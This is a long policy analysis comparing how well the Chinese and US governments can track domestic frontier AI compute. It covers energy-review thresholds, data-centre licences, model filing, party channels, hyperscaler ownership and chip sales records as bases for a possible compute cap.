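# Whether Beijing or Washington Has Better Visibility into Domestic Frontier AI Compute

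## What it means for a government to see AI compute

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, and the United States and China have more of it than any other country. The most capable models, called frontier models, need very large amounts. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That many chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and sit in buildings that nobody can easily move, so a government could try to limit AI development by limiting compute. A legal limit of this kind is a compute cap. To set and enforce one, a government needs visibility, meaning the information about compute that it holds or can promptly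 obtain. What a company knows about its own chips counts as visibility only if the government can promptly obtain it.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs many simple calculations at once. Each addition or multiplication is an operation, and a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. A chip is faster when it stores numbers less precisely, because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open databases on AI hardware, divides every other chip's rated speed by that figure, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The result, in H100-equivalents, lets analysts add up the computing power of Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips. The unit leaves out memory and the speed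 of connections between chips, which both matter a lot for training, so a million H100-equivalents of one chip can be more useful to a developer than a million of another.

A cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one job together. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 such systems. Developers use clusters for training runs, the computations that produce a model or train it further. Running the finished model to answer users is inference. Training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips, whereas small and medium-sized centres can handle inference and the training of small models, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy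 of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, on the uses of AI data centres.

A training run is measured in total operations and a cluster in operations per second, so the size of a run depends on both the cluster's speed and how long the cluster operates. Ten thousand H100s at their peak rated speed for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and 20,000 would finish the same run in 45 days. Real clusters operate below their peak speed, so real runs take longer.

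### Facilities, chips and workloads

A government can look for compute in three places: the buildings, the chips inside them and the work the chips do.

Facilities are the easiest to find. A large data centre needs land, a grid connection and extensive cooling, some of which outsiders can see from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, without official access, that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model that relates cooling equipment to power use, and company disclosures. The conversion from power to chips is the weakest step because it depends on which chips Huawei installed, which Epoch also had to estimate. Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper, thinks China could hide big clusters among aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity. That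 would limit what Washington can learn about China's compute, not what Beijing knows about it, and many claims about Chinese "opacity" confuse the two.

At the level of chips, a government needs to know how many there are, of what type, and who owns them. Sales records, customs data and company accounts all help. But ownership is a limited guide to who uses the chips, because most frontier developers do not own the ones they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes this point about its own figures. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so even a perfect national register of chips and their owners would contain very little about OpenAI.

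A government would most like to know who is training what and how large each run is, but this is also the hardest information to observe from outside. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and, based on reported figures, that its compute use over the year was split roughly evenly between research and inference. A company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, or one far larger run, and its chip count would be the same in either case.

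*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers already collect billing records and basic technical data, which could probably show whether a customer's job is training or inference and how many operations it has used. Finer details, such as the training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code. The paper also lists making these methods hard to evade as unfinished work. When a company trains on its own machines, as Google does, it keeps the records of its own computing, and a government has no outside provider to check them against.

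Heim and colleagues treated record keeping, verification and enforcement as separate jobs for these cloud firms, and a similar separation is useful for governments. Epoch can see Horinger but has no authority over it. If a legislature gave an agency authority over every large training run, the agency would still have no list of them. Enforcement also requires officials to notice a breach and be able to stop it, for instance by cutting off the chips or the power. When Heim and colleagues wrote, they found that oversight of frontier AI relied heavily on what companies chose to report, that companies had growing reasons to obscure that information, and that neither the 2023 US executive order nor the EU's AI Act had yet developed robust spot checks.

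It also matters which office holds a record. In July 2025 Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relayed a Bloomberg investigation of investment documents, tenders and filings from Xinjiang and Qinghai, two provincial-level regions in western China. Local authorities had approved the projects, and the applicants had named the chips they intended to install, Nvidia's H100s and H200s, both under US export restrictions. About 70 per cent of the capacity was to go into one state-owned site in Yiwu County. Local officials therefore had the type and number of planned chips on file, but these records don't establish whether anyone in Beijing had added them up or whether the chips ever arrived. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported in September that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which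 licenses data-centre and cloud operators, had since announced that it had integrated monitoring of computing power across the country. If the system works as the ministry described it, some of the information held by the provinces now reaches Beijing.

Washington has a similar problem. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data to compare AI clusters across countries. They called the Chinese numbers a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. This suggests that the Fed's economists had no better federal count available. The Commerce Department may still know more, since a central bank has no special access to the records of chip exporters or cloud companies.

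### Three kinds of cap

"A limit on AI compute" can refer to quite different laws. A per-run cap limits the number of operations a developer may use in a single training run. On its own, it would still let the developer buy any number of chips and use them for many runs or for inference. A per-cluster cap limits the speed of a cluster or the number of chips in it, but a developer subject only to this cap could still complete a very large run by taking longer.

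A national cap limits the total compute in a country, however its owners use it, so it would fall heavily on inference. An official at a Chinese state institute for the information industry forecast in 2026 that inference would account for 85 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity by 2030. The closest thing to a live proposal for a national cap would have the US impose one on China. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to use export rules to hold China's total AI compute to 10 per cent of American capacity, according to *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

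### How much compute there is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips amounts to about 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock grows about 1.8-fold in six months, so an official register half a year out of date would miss more than two-fifths of the current total.

Many writers still use a 2025 finding on how the total divides between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from June 2026 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cited the American share, giving its date as May 2025. The 2025 dataset consisted of systems the researchers could identify, and Chinese operators publicise theirs less.

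Newer figures come from tracking chips instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data, that puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives yearly figures from the same research. The American share of new supply was 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips but under 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. The two studies counted different things, so the change from 15 to 10 per cent is not evidence of a Chinese decline. The customs method also assigns a chip to the country where it lands, regardless of who uses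 it, and Chinese firms rent perhaps a fifth of their compute abroad, according to a November 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk.

The CSIS paper gives a starker comparison, with 14.3 million accelerators for the United States against 4.6 million for China. These figures are projections to the end of 2025 based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, not a count of chips in place in 2026. Harithas weighted all chips equally, so a modest Huawei chip counts as much as Nvidia's best. He left out smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. His Chinese total is also slightly inconsistent. The text gives 4.6 million, which matches the sum of its parts (2.69 million foreign chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million domestic ones), but the heading above those parts gives 4.8 million, and his reported gap of 9.5 million between the two countries fits only the larger number.

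Estimates of China's total compute in H100-equivalents have a wide margin of error. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and arrived at about 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, written by a colleague who had not seen that number, estimated how much compute Chinese AI services must need and arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because the second article admits to a lot of "vibes-based guessing" and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. By October the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had a figure of 4.6 million that counted legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented foreign capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США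 через облака*. The CSIS figure is the same number by coincidence, but in different units. The increase since April is about what one would expect if China's stock grew as fast as the world's, so the estimates may not conflict.

The Chinese government publishes its own totals. MIIT reported 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) for the end of June 2026, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry that reviews large investment projects, reported more than 2,450 for the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). The total for the end of September was 2,592, with 52 centres of more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The total rose 12 per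 cent in July and 6 per cent over the next two months. This slowdown may be real, or the two ministries may count differently.

Readers also cannot safely convert these totals into H100 equivalents, because the press reports do not give the number format used. The format makes a large difference. The CSIS paper lists an H100 at 4,000 trillion operations per second, about twice Epoch's figure for the same chip.

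Ownership is much more concentrated on the American side. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It draws on a dataset of chip purchases with known gaps, especially before 2023. The five companies' share is equivalent to 12 to 14 million H100s, depending on the estimate of the world total, and some of it is outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design. Much of this capacity is not used for frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's total.

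China's compute is spread more thinly across many developers, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted, and its biggest sites are smaller. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Local governments and state-owned investors built many of the Chinese centres, and CAICT found that these in particular could be better used.

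These facts are consistent with three views of which government sees more. The first is that Beijing does, because large projects in China need permits and licences and go through party channels. The second is that Washington does, because a few large companies own most American compute and chip sales leave records. The third is that neither government sees what a compute cap would require, however much each knows about buildings and chips.

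## The case that Beijing sees more, through permits, licences and party channels

In China, a company that wants to build a large data centre must register the project and pass an energy review before construction starts. It needs a licence to rent the machines to others, and if it trains a chatbot there, it must file the model with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Officials can also summon and question its managers, as they did over purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025. Through these channels, officials can collect information about a cluster from its planning to the release of a model trained on it, and on this view Beijing has a better picture of its domestic compute than Washington has of its own.

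This case draws on Chinese regulations, official notices and American testimony, none of which states it outright. The strongest version is that Chinese officials know where the big clusters are and who runs them, and can get an answer about the rest whenever they ask. It does not claim that any ministry keeps a list of training runs.

### Project approval and energy review

A company first registers an investment project with the local development commission, the NDRC's counterpart in a province, city or county. It gives its own details and the project's name, location, scale, content and total cost. In these filings, the applicants in Xinjiang and Qinghai named the Nvidia chips they planned to install, but another applicant could describe its data centre without mentioning chips.

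Energy review is more demanding. Under the NDRC's national measures, which took effect in September 2025, a developer may not begin construction until the project has passed, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Provinces write their own versions. In Inner Mongolia, one of the country's main data-centre regions, the 2025 rules require the developer, or a consultant it hires, to write a report on the site layout, the main equipment and meters, the project's annual energy use, its carbon emissions and its effect on local energy targets. The developer signs a pledge that the report is true and submits it through an online platform. An outside assessor evaluates it within seven working days, and the reviewing office decides within 12, or 22 in complicated cases.

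The report has no required field for the number of chips or for training operations. It must cover energy-using equipment, which in a data centre means mostly servers, so a diligent reviewer could learn what type of servers the developer plans to install and how many. How much the government learns about chips this way depends on the reviewer.

Projects that use less than 1,000 tonnes of standard coal a year, the unit Chinese officials use to measure energy, are exempt from review. A tonne contains 29.3 gigajoules, or about 8,140 kilowatt-hours, so the exemption ends at 8.14 million kilowatt-hours a year. xAI's Colossus drew 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which comes to 13,140 kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use. At that rate, the exemption covers about 620 chips. The same conversion works for the higher thresholds, which determine who does the review.

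| Annual energy use (tonnes of standard coal) | Reviewing office in Inner Mongolia | Electricity per year | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | None; the developer files a short declaration | Under 8.1 million kWh | Under 620 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | County | 8.1 to 41 million kWh | 620 to 3,100 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | City | 41 to 81 million kWh | 3,100 to 6,200 |
| 10,000 or more | Region | 81 million kWh or more | 6,200 or more |
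| 500,000 or more, in designated sectors | NDRC | 4.1 billion kWh or more | 310,000 or more |

This trigger is low for frontier AI. A cluster of 620 H100s would need about four years to finish a run that 10,000 H100s could complete in 90 days. CAICT's benchmark for training a large model from scratch is a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips, which corresponds to about 16,000 tonnes a year and therefore to a provincial-level review. MIIT counted 52 centres above that size at the end of September 2026, so there are few of the files that matter most for a compute cap.

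The conversion is approximate because Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent, which would lower the trigger to about 440 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, more computing power fits under the same threshold. The 2025 revision also appears to have loosened the rule. The NDRC's superseded 2023 rule exempted a project only if it used less than 1,000 tonnes and less than 5 million kilowatt-hours, enough for about 380 chips. Provincial rules written since then, including Shaanxi's of October 2025, keep the 1,000-tonne limit, but Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects* describes the new exemption without the electricity limit.

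The NDRC itself reviews very few projects. For the 500,000-tonne threshold, Inner Mongolia's rules let officials convert electricity either by its physical energy content, as above, or by the coal that power stations burn to generate it, and they use the higher total. Generating a kilowatt-hour takes roughly 0.3 kilograms of standard coal, so the second method lowers the threshold to about 130,000 chips. Even then, Horinger's 170 megawatts of computing equipment would use around 450,000 tonnes a year before cooling. Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, is therefore close to the threshold for its file to go to Beijing instead of the regional capital, Hohhot. The file would go to Hohhot if the NDRC has not designated data centres as a key sector.

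After approval, the developer must report changes in its main energy-using equipment, and officials can order a correction if annual consumption exceeds the approved level by 10 per cent. These rules matter for a compute cap because a company can add chips to an existing building much faster than it can build a new one. Shaanxi goes further and treats a project that only involves buying equipment as started once the equipment arrives and installation begins. Inner Mongolia bans splitting a project to avoid review. Its officials can halt construction or operation, and local governments can close a site that fails to comply. But projects that involve state secrets are exempt from both the review and the short declaration, so these files would contain little about a military cluster.

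Some officials check compliance. *2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists spot checks that the city of Beijing's development commission (北京市发展改革委) made in late 2025, including checks on two private data-centre projects and a China Unicom communications hub. The inspectors checked all three online and found no violations. An online check can compare documents and meter readings, but it cannot establish which chips are in the building.

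### Data-centre and cloud licences

Companies that sell data-centre space or cloud computing to the public need an internet data centre (IDC) licence from MIIT or one of its provincial branches. Applicants describe their company, staff, technical plans and security arrangements. The licence identifies the holder as a seller of computing services but does not record how many chips it has. A developer that trains only on its own machines does not need the licence for that work, because it is not selling computing services, though a large enough site would still have to pass energy review.

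Cities have added their own conditions. *关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025), a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (上海市经济信息化委), invites computing providers to apply to join a list of recommended suppliers. An applicant needs an IDC licence or an internet service licence, and its site must send data to the city's energy-monitoring platform. The city also inspects compute facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to the commission's 2026 notice on energy inspections. China's standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so 800 racks total 2 megawatts, enough for roughly 1,300 H100-class chips.

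The real-name rules in China's Cybersecurity Law require network operators to verify a user's identity before providing services such as network access, so a cloud provider should know which company has rented its chips. It will also have billing records showing how many chips the customer rented and for how long. The government does not automatically receive this information, but the provider holds a Chinese licence and has strong reasons to cooperate. If the customer is a reseller or a shell company, however, the name on the contract will not be the developer's.

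Subsidy applications are the closest thing to a record of workloads. The Shanghai commission's 2026 notice on computing subsidies offers "compute vouchers" to companies that rent AI computing power from unrelated firms to develop or apply large models and AI agents. A company can apply directly or through a provider that uses the city's platform for allocating compute. The city therefore learns that a named company rented compute for a named purpose. However, only companies that want the money apply, and a group that rents from its own cloud subsidiary does not qualify, which excludes Alibaba's model developers when they use Alibaba's cloud, for example.

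### Filing a generative AI service

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires companies to file public generative AI services before launch. Guangzhou's official guide to algorithm and model filing describes three procedures. A provider of recommendation or similar algorithms files basic information and a safety self-assessment in the CAC's online system. The developer of a large model applies to the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model before sending the application to the CAC in Beijing for a second review. A company that builds a service on someone else's filed model completes a simpler registration.

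In the large-model filing, the developer describes the model's functions, how it works, its training data and its content moderation. The developer also submits a safety assessment, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, including one without the extra moderation layer, so officials can examine the model directly. The filing guide does not list the number of chips, the location of the cluster or the number of operations among the materials.

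Officials may still be able to estimate a model's training operations from information they can request. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data when regulators inspect them. The number of operations in the main training phase of a standard language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. To make this estimate, a regulator would need to know the model's size as well as its training data. The estimate would leave out failed runs, experiments and later rounds of training, and it would be too high for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many Chinese models do.

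The filing's timing and scope are bigger problems. It comes after training, so it can't help stop a run in progress. It also applies only to services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company can train a model for internal research or foreign customers without filing it, and a lab seeking dangerous capabilities would have no reason to launch a public service that requires filing.

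Institutions can collect more than the CAC does. Peking University has a register of in-house model projects, with fields for whether a team is pre-training its own model or adapting an existing one, whether the work is still in development, and whether any running service uses a campus server, a domestic cloud or a foreign cloud. It shows that a state institution can require its own researchers to disclose unfinished models, but a university has far more authority over its staff than a city has over a technology company.

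### Party committees, shareholdings and instructions

The Chinese Communist Party expects a company with three or more party members to set up a party organisation. The state owns the three big telecommunications operators, which run many data centres, and appoints their leaders. Local governments and state-owned investors also built many of the AI centres. In these cases officials can ask the managers they appointed for information, without needing any special legal power.

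Beijing's visibility into private developers is harder to establish. State-backed funds have bought stakes of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and ByteDance's came with a board seat. But the stakes were mainly meant to influence online content, and a director of a media subsidiary does not necessarily see the group's chip inventory. A party committee inside a private company may include senior engineers or may do little beyond organising meetings, so its existence does not establish that information about compute reaches higher party bodies.

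Beijing's treatment of Nvidia chips is better evidence, because it concerns the companies and hardware that a cap would cover. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported that authorities had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other firms to explain why they were buying it. The US then allowed sales of the more powerful H200. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs agents had instructions not to let the H200 in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary.

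Buyers seem to have followed the instructions. In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission by Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn. Lohn said this was apparently due to a party policy of supporting domestic chipmakers even if this causes near-term shortages.

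Lutnick was describing Chinese purchases from the American side, and other explanations are possible, such as delays in licensing or the terms of sale. China Securities Journal reported in June 2026 that Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, below its target. Its president blamed the supply of AI chips, telling investors that the company had wanted to buy chips but for a long time could not get them. American controls could explain that as well as Chinese ones.

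Still, the summonses are direct evidence that officials could question large firms about individual chip purchases, and the reported instructions are evidence that they could influence the answers. Both powers are useful for a cap, but this evidence doesn't establish that officials knew what firms already owned. Lohn also notes that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips despite restrictions on both sides, so some buyers had reasons to hide purchases from Beijing as well as Washington.

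### Scattered and inflated records

These channels were built to steer investment, save energy and control content. Each office collects what its own job requires, and the records were not designed to be combined. A 2024 action plan for data centres divides responsibility for its targets among the NDRC, MIIT, the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration, with other ministries involved in particular tasks. Responsibility is also divided at lower levels. In Guizhou, another major data-centre province, provincial rules have the development commission draft energy-review policies with the industry and energy departments. A December 2025 draft from the city of Beijing proposes city-level review of projects from 5,000 tonnes, whereas Inner Mongolia's regional office starts at 10,000.

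CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a report on connecting the country's computing resources, lists finding compute, dispatching it and using it well among the practical difficulties. It also describes separate networks organised by industry and by region. A July 2026 feature in a Guiyang newspaper calls centres that regions built on their own, with different standards, "compute islands". These complaints are about finding spare capacity for customers, which requires current information about what is idle. A government needs less information if it only wants to know which large clusters exist. Still, the complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing already has a complete and usable inventory.

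Outsiders can find many of the same sites. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the American policy group SCSP, identified 207 AI data centres from public information. An analyst at a consultancy affiliated with MIIT had counted more than 250 that developers had finished or begun by mid-2024. The dates and criteria differ, so the counts are not directly comparable, but Beijing may have only a modest advantage over a well-resourced outsider in locating facilities. Strider and SCSP also found 856 organisations involved as owners, operators, suppliers or in other roles, so Chinese officials have many organisations they could question.

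The same study found over 750 exaflops of announced or operating capacity at 184 of the centres, against a national target of 105 exaflops of AI compute for 2025. Some local governments probably exaggerate, because officials gain from large projects, and about half of the 207 centres existed only as announcements. But the gap doesn't prove that they do, because the official total for the end of 2025 was far higher than either number. The National Data Administration put it at 1,590 exaflops, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported that the total had reached 1,880 exaflops by the end of March 2026.

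A change in how officials count may explain much of the overshoot. The official total for 2025 is about fifteen times the target, and an H100 performs almost fifteen times as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers (989 trillion) as with 32-bit numbers (67 trillion). If the planners counted 32-bit operations for the target and the statisticians counted 16-bit operations for the result, a large part of the overshoot would disappear. This is only a possibility, because these accounts do not give the number format for either figure. That omission is a serious weakness in either case, since a cap written in exaflops would be meaningless until officials agreed on the format.

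Hohhot, which includes Horinger, claimed more than 125 exaflops of compute in June 2026, 96 per cent of it for AI, according to Lian Peng (廉鹏, 2026) in a newspaper on the website of China's statistics bureau. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 80 exaflops at 16-bit precision. That one site would account for two-thirds of the city's claimed AI compute, so the claim looks plausible and might even be low. But one city cannot settle the question for the country, and Epoch's figure is an estimate.

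Misreporting can also go the other way. A developer that wants to pass energy review has a reason to understate consumption, and the 2024 plan directs officials to punish violations such as faked energy savings. Under the same plan, a city whose established data centres are less than half full should not, in principle, plan new large ones, which gives local officials a reason to overstate occupancy. The figures that reach Beijing reflect a mix of these incentives.

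### National monitoring from 2026

The central government is trying to fix the problem. In January 2026 MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland and at key computing companies by the end of the year, according to a state television report on Huanqiu. The regions and companies are to connect in two groups through a national system called the China Computing Platform. The notice also calls for data quality checks and better analysis. In September, before the deadline, MIIT announced that it had integrated monitoring across the country, which suggests that the work was well advanced.

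If automatic collection works, it is the strongest single piece of evidence that Beijing sees more. It would reduce the delay that quickly puts any register of compute out of date, and it would bring provincial data to one ministry. But the state television report refers only to data on computing resources and does not list the indicators. The stated purposes, matching supply with demand and helping regions plan capacity, require data on the amount, type and use of computing power, but not the identity of each customer or the number of operations in each training run.

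A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invites suppliers to join a platform for monitoring and allocating compute. Suppliers that join must report the type and scale of their computing resources and provide service through the platform. Participation is by application, and the notice is aimed at companies with capacity to sell. MIIT's 2025 national plan for connecting computing resources has a similar limit, since it gives standard identifiers to "public" compute, meaning capacity available to outside users, but not to companies' private clusters.

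The networks already in operation are also smaller than one might expect from the national totals. The national supercomputing internet, a state-backed platform where users can rent capacity at different centres, had connected just over 30 major centres, according to another Huanqiu report. Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computer engineering, calculated that the average user draws on about three centres at once. The platform's operators can see such a user's activity at all three, which no single centre can, so connecting the centres improves the state's view of workloads as well as capacity.

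### Asking firms when the need arises

Those who think Beijing sees more answer most of these objections by arguing that a state that can question any company at any time does not need to keep everything on file. Beijing could, they say, call in the heads of ten or twenty developers, demand their chip inventories and training plans, and within a week have a better picture than any voluntary system would provide.

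This reply is strong when officials know whom to ask, as they evidently did in the H20 case, where the buyers were famous companies. Few developers have enough compute for a frontier run, and most of them have filed public models with the CAC. Supply is also moving towards companies that Beijing can reach easily. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the domestic market in 2025, and that about half of those sales were Huawei's (Chan 2026). Before 2023 Nvidia had more than 90 per cent. Chan did not himself draw the conclusion about Beijing's reach, but a government can count domestic chips at a handful of designers and foundries (chip factories) without relying on their buyers.

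The reply is weaker for a company that officials have no reason to suspect. They would not know to summon a new developer that had no public product and rented chips through intermediaries. They could identify the building from the energy files, but it might belong to a cloud provider with hundreds of customers. The provider would then need to tell them which customer was using thousands of chips at once. Officials could demand this information, but they would have to think to ask for it, and a 90-day run leaves limited time.

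Even a provider may not know how much compute a developer uses in total. Fang Lei, an executive at the computing vendor Jiuzhang, told China Securities Journal that a company building foundation models could combine compute from his firm and others over fast private networks. He expects customers, not providers, to build the systems that divide the work, so each provider would know only its own part of the job. Splitting a single large training run across distant sites is technically difficult, so this matters more today for experiments and inference than for the biggest runs. If combining compute from several providers becomes routine, though, only the developer will know the total.

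That is a problem under a cap, because the developer would have the strongest reason to lie. Chinese companies currently have little to lose by telling officials how much compute they have, and local governments have something to gain by exaggerating it. A cap would reverse both incentives. Provinces that now advertise their exaflops would have reason to understate them to protect local companies, and a managing director would know that an honest answer could stop a training run. Officials would need chip deliveries, electricity readings and cloud bills to check what they were told. Beijing can demand all of these, but their value as a check depends on whether someone has already matched them to the same cluster, and MIIT began that work only in 2026.

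## The case that Washington sees more, through a few large owners and chip sales records

Private researchers have already matched chips, electricity supply and company statements to many of the largest clusters in the United States. They can do this because a few companies own most American AI compute, a few others sell the chips, and all of them leave public evidence when they build. On this view, federal officials could get a fair estimate of the country's compute from published sources, and a much better one by asking roughly ten companies.

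The strongest version of this case that the evidence supports is that Washington can count chips more accurately than Beijing, because several companies with different interests keep records of the same chips. The case combines Epoch AI's research on chip ownership and data centres with company accounts, local permits and a 2026 paper on verifying international AI agreements. Neither Epoch AI's research nor the 2026 paper compares the two governments.

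| Record | Facilities | Chips | Workloads | When it is available | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' inventories and cloud billing | All their sites | Type and number | Customer, chips rented and for how long | At once | The companies |
| Chip sellers' sales records | Little | Type, number and direct buyer | Nothing | Weeks or months before the chips start work | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
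| Securities filings | Some large projects | Total spending, rarely chip numbers | Nothing | Up to about four months after the spending | The federal markets regulator and the public |
| Utility and permit records | Location, power and planned dates | Little | Nothing | Often before construction | Utilities, state and local offices |
| Satellite tracking | Location, building progress and cooling | An estimate from power | Nothing | Days to months after a change | Research groups and their customers |

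### A few large owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for theirs, according to Epoch AI, so Washington could learn about both developers' compute from the owners. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave. Google and Meta presumably train mostly on their own machines, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns most of what it uses. Seven companies therefore own most of the compute behind five of the leading American developers.

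Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide, or 78 per cent, to a named owner. They write "chips", but the figures are probably in H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch's count in that unit. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these too, leaving something like a million. That would still be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, CAICT's benchmark for training a large model.

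Owners also rent from each other. Meta has deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes. To avoid counting the same chips twice, officials would need to ask each company separately how much compute it owns and how much it rents.

Nvidia told investors that customers outside its top five led its data-centre growth in the quarter to January 2026, so the number of owners Washington would need to ask may be rising. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would make the users easier to track even if there were more owners.

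### Chip sellers' records

Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that American companies buy from others. They often sell to server manufacturers, which deliver the finished machines to the final customer. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate buyer, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Sales records therefore give officials early warning of new clusters.

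Nvidia seems to know a good deal about the final customers too. It regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies. In the quarter to January 2026, its top five customers accounted for slightly over half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates argues that this share must include purchases through server makers, because direct sales alone could hardly reach half. Nvidia does not publish a figure for each company, so analysts estimate them.

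These estimates can be well off. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024. Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000. It never confirmed whether it met that target, so nobody outside Meta and Nvidia can say how much of the difference is Omdia's error. Nvidia's sales records would probably settle the question.

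The ledger would be much less useful for Google. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25 per cent of all AI compute sold since 2022, and around three-quarters of that is on its own TPU chips. Officials would have to ask Google or Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. Epoch used Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12–13 billion on these chips in 2025. Amazon also has its own chips.

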